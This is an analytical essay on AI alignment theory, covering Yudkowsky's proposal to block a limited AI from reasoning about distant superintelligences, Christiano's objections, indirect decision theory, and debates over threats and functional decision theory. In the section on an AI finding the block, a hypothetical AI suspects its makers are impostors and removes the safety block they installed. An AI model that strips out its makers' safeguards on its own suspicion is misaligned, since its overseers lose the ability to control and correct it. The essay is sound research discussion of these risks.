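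Keeping the AI from reasoning about distant minds is meant to prevent threats and stop it from mistaking a simulator for its programmers. It would also address two dangers that the AI can't remove by refusing to give in to threats. To predict a hostile superintelligence accurately, the AI might have to run a close model of one, and that model could take control of the AI from inside. A detailed model of an alien civilization might also contain conscious beings, whom the AI could harm by simulating them. Yudkowsky calls this "mindcrime".

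A limited AI would lose little by ignoring distant superintelligences, because Yudkowsky knows of no job for such an AI that requires thinking about them. One of his examples is putting two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate. That would take extremely advanced biology, but the AI wouldn't need to consider what happens in other galaxies. An AI that doesn't think about distant superintelligences would also be a poor target for their threats.

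An intelligent AI would probably come across the subject of distant minds anyway. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in a universe with so many stars. One possible answer is that superintelligences exist but stay hidden, and to judge that answer the AI would have to think about what they want. An AI kept from reasoning about distant minds would have to leave the puzzle alone. Its designers would also be working against a general incentive, because an AI with almost any goal does better if it understands its world, and it might see the missing knowledge as something to acquire.

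Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that nobody had investigated how to build an exclusion that an AI would keep when it examined and changed itself. One obvious obstacle he saw is that most facts bear on many others. An AI that studies how life began on Earth learns something about how often it begins elsewhere. To predict what an astronomer or a novelist will write next, it may have to predict their thoughts about aliens. Designers could perhaps let it treat alien civilizations only as a number per galaxy, but they would still have to decide which conclusions it could draw from that number.

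### Why this would not work for CEV

An imperfect exclusion might be good enough for an AI that does only one job. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the questions an AI considers would lead it to think about distant superintelligences, and that the exclusion stops 99.99% of those trains of thought. An AI that considers a million questions and then shuts down has about a 10% chance of lapsing at least once. An autonomous AI that considers a trillion questions would lapse about 100,000 times.

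Yudkowsky makes the proposal only for AIs that are not autonomous. An AI that carries out CEV is supposed to act on what people would want if they knew everything it knows, so whatever it ignores is missing from their deliberation too. If it spread through many galaxies, it might physically meet another civilization and would need to have thought about how to behave. It would also miss every acausal trade that the extrapolated people would have welcomed. The ban on reasoning about distant minds could be permanent, because nobody would be able to make such an AI reconsider.

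Keeping the AI from reasoning about distant minds in its own planning would not be enough either, because the people it extrapolates could still give in to a distant superintelligence. Keeping those people from reasoning about distant minds as well would raise the same problems as deleting their fear of threats.

### Whether the danger deserves attention

Christiano told Yudkowsky that he found the danger of simulating a hostile superintelligence "really unconcerning". He thought it would matter only if AI development on Earth were extremely slow, because an imagined alien AI could overpower the real one only if speculating about aliens were a much better way to produce a powerful AI than what the developers were already doing. He thought developing AI that slowly was a dead-end strategy for other reasons.

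He also thought that such a powerful AI would have to judge for itself which thoughts it could handle, so a special rule about aliens would add little. Yudkowsky's reply concerned an AI deliberately limited to using a fraction of its computing power. Suppose it used 1% of that power for planning and 5% for modelling a hostile agent. The agent would have five times as much computing power as the AI's own planning, and it would not share the AI's restraint. The speed of AI development doesn't affect this case, so Yudkowsky's reply seems right for the kind of AI he wanted to build first.

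Christiano also objected that raising this danger could damage the reputation of AI safety. He thought people should meet a higher standard of proof before raising concerns that AI researchers will dismiss as crazy, because if such concerns often turn out to be baseless, nobody will listen to the real ones that sound just as strange. Yudkowsky agreed that he would not start with this danger when talking to people who already had trouble taking the subject seriously, just as he leaves nanotechnology out of his examples even though he considers the physics straightforward.

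This disagreement was therefore partly about what to say in public, and on that question the two were close. It also concerned only hostile minds inside the AI. Christiano took simulated copies and malign priors much more seriously, so his lack of concern here is not evidence that he would dismiss every way distant agents could influence an AI.

### An AI that finds the block

Another objection is that an AI would discover the exclusion and remove it. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, a post on Less Wrong, tells this as a story about an AI slightly smarter than its makers. They gave it a limited task and made it value leaving humanity unharmed, but did not design every detail of how it thinks.

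The AI reads Vernor Vinge's story *True Names*, in which hackers hunt a criminal known as the Mailman. His replies take so long that he might be sending them from beyond Earth. The AI sees a resemblance to its own position. People trust that others who look and act like them have similar minds, but the AI isn't human and has to check what its makers are. While checking, it notices that something stops it whenever it tries to think about how distant superintelligences relate to its values.

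All the evidence suggests that the AI's makers blocked it from reasoning about distant minds in order to protect it. But a distant superintelligence might already have influenced the AI and installed the block to avoid discovery, and it might now be posing as humanity. The AI feels obliged to rule this out, so it removes the block. Its only remaining protection is whatever its makers did to its values.

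The block is weak evidence of an impostor. Suppose the AI starts with a 1% suspicion that its makers are not who they seem, and thinks real makers would install such a block half the time. Finding the block raises the suspicion to about 2% if an impostor would always install one, but lowers it to 0.1% if an impostor would do so only 5% of the time. The 5% rate is plausible for an impostor that still wants to threaten the AI, since it needs the AI to think about it. An impostor that has already succeeded would have more reason to install the block, to avoid being discovered.

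Even a small suspicion that it was serving an impostor might lead the AI to check, because it could lose everything it values if the suspicion were true. It would be willing to give up a lot to find out, and it would underestimate the danger of checking, because the block keeps it from thinking about what distant superintelligences might do to it. Its makers could explain the danger in general terms beforehand, but an AI that suspected them would have no reason to believe the explanation.

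The story assumes that the block is incomplete. An AI can't suspect a distant superintelligence unless it can think of one, so a more thorough block would have prevented the suspicion as well as the investigation. An AI that really accepted correction from its makers might also report the block instead of removing it. The post's author admits obvious objections to generalizing from a single scenario, but still expects such blocks to be "metastable", lasting only until something disturbs them.

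The author would rather give the AI sound defences of its own, which it would have no reason to remove, but has no idea how. The title's claim that exclusion is harder than building such defences is therefore unproven. The story still gives a good reason not to rely on exclusion alone, since an AI that removed the exclusion would be unprepared for distant agents.

### Leaving decision theory to reflection

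Christiano suggests that designers may not need to choose a decision theory at all. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, which comes from his blog on AI control, begins with the usual way of stating an AI's goal. Let *U*(*w*) be how good a person would judge a possible world *w* to be after an idealized process of reflection. The AI should then take the action *a* with the highest value of

E[*U*(*w*) | do(*a*)]

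which is the value it expects the world to have if it does *a*. This formula already contains a decision theory. Someone must specify which worlds are possible and how likely each is, and must also say what "if it does *a*" means. A causal reasoner and a functional reasoner would read that phrase differently and get different answers in Newcomb's problem.

Christiano replaces worlds with actions. Let *U′*(*a*) be how good the person would judge the action *a* to be after the same reflection. The AI takes the action with the highest expected *U′*(*a*). The person who reflects decides whether the AI should pay a blackmailer, and whether an action should count as a choice of policy. Soares and Fallenstein considered asking an AI which decision theory people would want. Under Christiano's definition, people don't have to name a theory even after reflecting, as long as they can judge actions.

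He thinks *U′* may be easier to define than *U*. Possible worlds are vast and complicated, and someone might have to change a lot before they could evaluate one, whereas actions are closer to ordinary experience. The reflection must be powerful enough to work out what an action would lead to, but it only needs to be as wise as the AI. If people would approve of an action because of a consequence that the AI couldn't foresee them caring about, their approval can't guide the AI.

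The AI acts on its best guess until it knows what people would conclude. Suppose a distant superintelligence threatens to cause great suffering unless the AI gives it some galaxies, and the AI thinks there is a 70% chance that people would decide on reflection that it should refuse. The table gives scores the AI might expect people to assign.

| Action | Score if they favor refusing (70%) | Score if they favor paying (30%) | Expected score |
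|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 100 | 20 | 76 |
| Pay | 90 | 99 | 92.7 |
| Wait until the answer is clearer | 98 | 97 | 97.7 |

The AI waits, as a sensible person would. If it believed the threatener would treat delay as refusal, it would give in, even though it thought people would probably turn out to favor refusing.

### What guides the AI in the meantime

That last case is a problem for delegation. An AI that is unsure how to respond to threats still responds in some way, and a distant agent could predict and exploit that response. The agent could also threaten something so bad that refusing would score −1,000 if people favored giving in. The AI would then give in even if it thought there was only a 1% chance that people favored doing so.

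Christiano's definition avoids the simplest kind of circularity, because *U′*(*a*) is a definite number for each action and an AI can pick the action with the highest estimate without settling what "do(*a*)" means. Its estimates still depend on the probabilities it starts with, and a malign prior could distort the estimates before anyone had reflected on them. If the people who reflect can observe or simulate the AI, its behavior might also affect the scores they give.

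Christiano himself raises a further difficulty. A superintelligence will probably have to decide what to think about, rather than score every action and pick the best, and its internal parts may need to work toward a common aim. Maximizing the expected value of the world might be a useful way to organize those parts, and he doesn't know whether maximizing *U′* would work as well. He considers this the best reason to study decision theory now, but a weaker and subtler one than people often assume, and he is not convinced that an AI couldn't do that work instead.

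When distant agents are involved, an AI's choice of what to compute could matter a great deal. Suppose the part of the AI that assigns computing time decides to simulate a threatener because the results would be informative. The AI has taken no outward action for anyone to judge, but it has given the threatener a reason to carry out its threat. Similarly, an AI in a commitment race may lose its bargaining position just by learning what another agent has demanded.

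Some early choices would also be hard to undo. An AI that started out with causal decision theory could commit itself to something better, but the commitment would cover only predictions made afterwards. Elias Schmied wrote a companion to his *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, and Yudkowsky made this point in its comments, writing that a causal reasoner who makes such a commitment "loses all precommitment races".

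Schmied argues in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* that the difference between making a general commitment and always having followed functional decision theory hardly matters for humans, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough to tell the two apart. He thinks the same is true of almost all agents in the universe. This is persuasive for a person, whose mind is hard to model from far away, but less so for an AI. A distant superintelligence might only need to know that civilizations like ours tend to build AIs that begin as causal reasoners, not the details of any one mind.

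Schmied's readers raised the opposite worry, that people might bind themselves too early and to the wrong thing. One thought that future AIs would be better placed to decide, being more intelligent and able to modify themselves. Schmied replied that his general commitment is deliberately vague, so anyone who later found that it required something crazy could decide they had never meant that. This vagueness makes the commitment safer to adopt but weakens it as a defence, because a threatener could hope that an AI facing a terrible threat would decide it had never meant to refuse threats of that size.

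The same reader pointed out that the decision theory an AI starts with could affect where it ends up. An evidential reasoner might look for ways to cooperate with distant civilizations and commit itself to doing so, while a causal reasoner would see no reason to. Schmied doubts that the difference matters so much, because he thinks an AI using a causal theory that accounts for logical connections would also cooperate. If the reader is right, two AIs that delegated the question to the same people could make different permanent commitments before those people answered.

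Designers could reduce these risks by having the AI avoid making commitments or modelling particular distant agents until the reflection had settled how it should treat them. Under this temporary epistemic exclusion, other agents could still commit first, and the AI would need to understand enough about the danger to know when to end the exclusion.

### Whether a superintelligence would run a formal theory

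How much the designers must settle in advance depends on how a superintelligence would make decisions. Schmied debated this with a commenter under *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, which he published around July 2026.

The commenter thinks an AI built for CEV would need a nearly optimal decision theory from the start, because humans could not control it. It would also need enormous computing power, so it would redesign itself and its hardware many times. All its safety properties, including its decision theory, would have to "tile", or carry over from each version to the next. The theory would also have to work with limited computing power and adapt as that power grew. The commenter says nobody knows how to design such a theory.

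The AI would also have to avoid mistakes about other agents. It would have to recognize extremely intelligent and malicious ones, some of which might already have committed themselves, without thinking about them in a way that gave them an advantage. The commenter therefore rejects the idea that an AI could reason loosely and rely on its general good sense.

To show how informal reasoning can fail, the commenter describes a brilliant person playing the prisoner's dilemma against a machine that has cooperated with functional agents. The person correctly works out that a functional agent would cooperate here, and does the same. The machine defects because it has predicted that this person will cooperate whatever it does, whereas a functional agent would have cooperated only if the machine did too. With the payoffs used earlier, the machine gets 3 points and the person gets nothing.

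Schmied expects a superintelligence to reason informally, as people do, but to put far more effort into rough calculations. The commenter's example shows that copying a theory's answers is not enough when others can see how an agent reaches them, but it doesn't show that an informal reasoner must fail. One who really would have defected against a defector would have done as well as the functional agent, provided the machine could read them. An agent's protection comes from how its choice depends on the other agent's, and it could acquire the right dependence through learning as well as programming.

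If Schmied is right, an AI's response to threats would depend on which arguments it found convincing. His post describes an AI that someone blackmails the moment it is created, before it can commit itself. He accepts that agents who refuse blackmail do better overall, but thinks this only shows that an agent should become a refuser beforehand. For refusal to make sense once it is blackmailed, the AI would need an unusual belief about reality, such as that its refusal prevents the blackmail in other branches, that refusing makes its present situation impossible, or that it is an abstract computation whose result determines whether the blackmail occurs.

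Another commenter compares refusal to poker, where the best strategy sometimes requires a player to fold at random even though raising would have a better expected result. The commenter argues that a game theorist would give this advice even for a single game against an alien the player will never meet again, and that nobody considers it metaphysics. Schmied replies that a theorist who said so would be wrong, and would be relying on habits from a game people usually play many times. An informal superintelligence might agree with either of them, so its makers could not assume that it would refuse threats merely because it was intelligent.

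*A cat-belling problem for FDT* (jessicata, 2026), posted on Less Wrong in October, raises a more basic objection to the formal approach, arguing that functional decision theory cannot be made precise. The theory asks what would follow if a program had produced a different output from the one it does produce. If the program that decides about blackmail returns "refuse", the AI must compare its options by asking what would have happened if the same program had returned "pay". But a program's output is a mathematical fact, so this resembles asking what would follow if 2 + 2 were 5, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction.

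Yudkowsky and Soares had called this difficulty perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, but they described it as technical rather than philosophical. The new argument is that it is also philosophical, and jessicata thinks the question has no answer. This criticism applies to the formula in their paper, not to updateless decision theory or other related theories. If the criticism is correct, the AI that the commenter wants could not run functional decision theory as published.

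Research on the alternatives is also far from finished. Abram Demski has been working on proofs that a decision theory would tile. He writes in *Coherent care* that he has many ideas for the next proof but has struggled to narrow them down to an achievable step. Wei Dai, commenting on Schmied's post, says he once expected fairly rapid progress in decision theory, but that it has now stalled significantly.

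So nobody can currently meet the commenter's standard. It counts against launching an autonomous AI for CEV soon, but it doesn't specify which theory designers should install. Yudkowsky's plan to build limited AIs first would allow more time for this research, though an AI with an epistemic exclusion could only partly help. It could study twins, predictors and blackmail in small abstract games, but it couldn't work out how a real distant superintelligence might exploit the theory it had helped to design.
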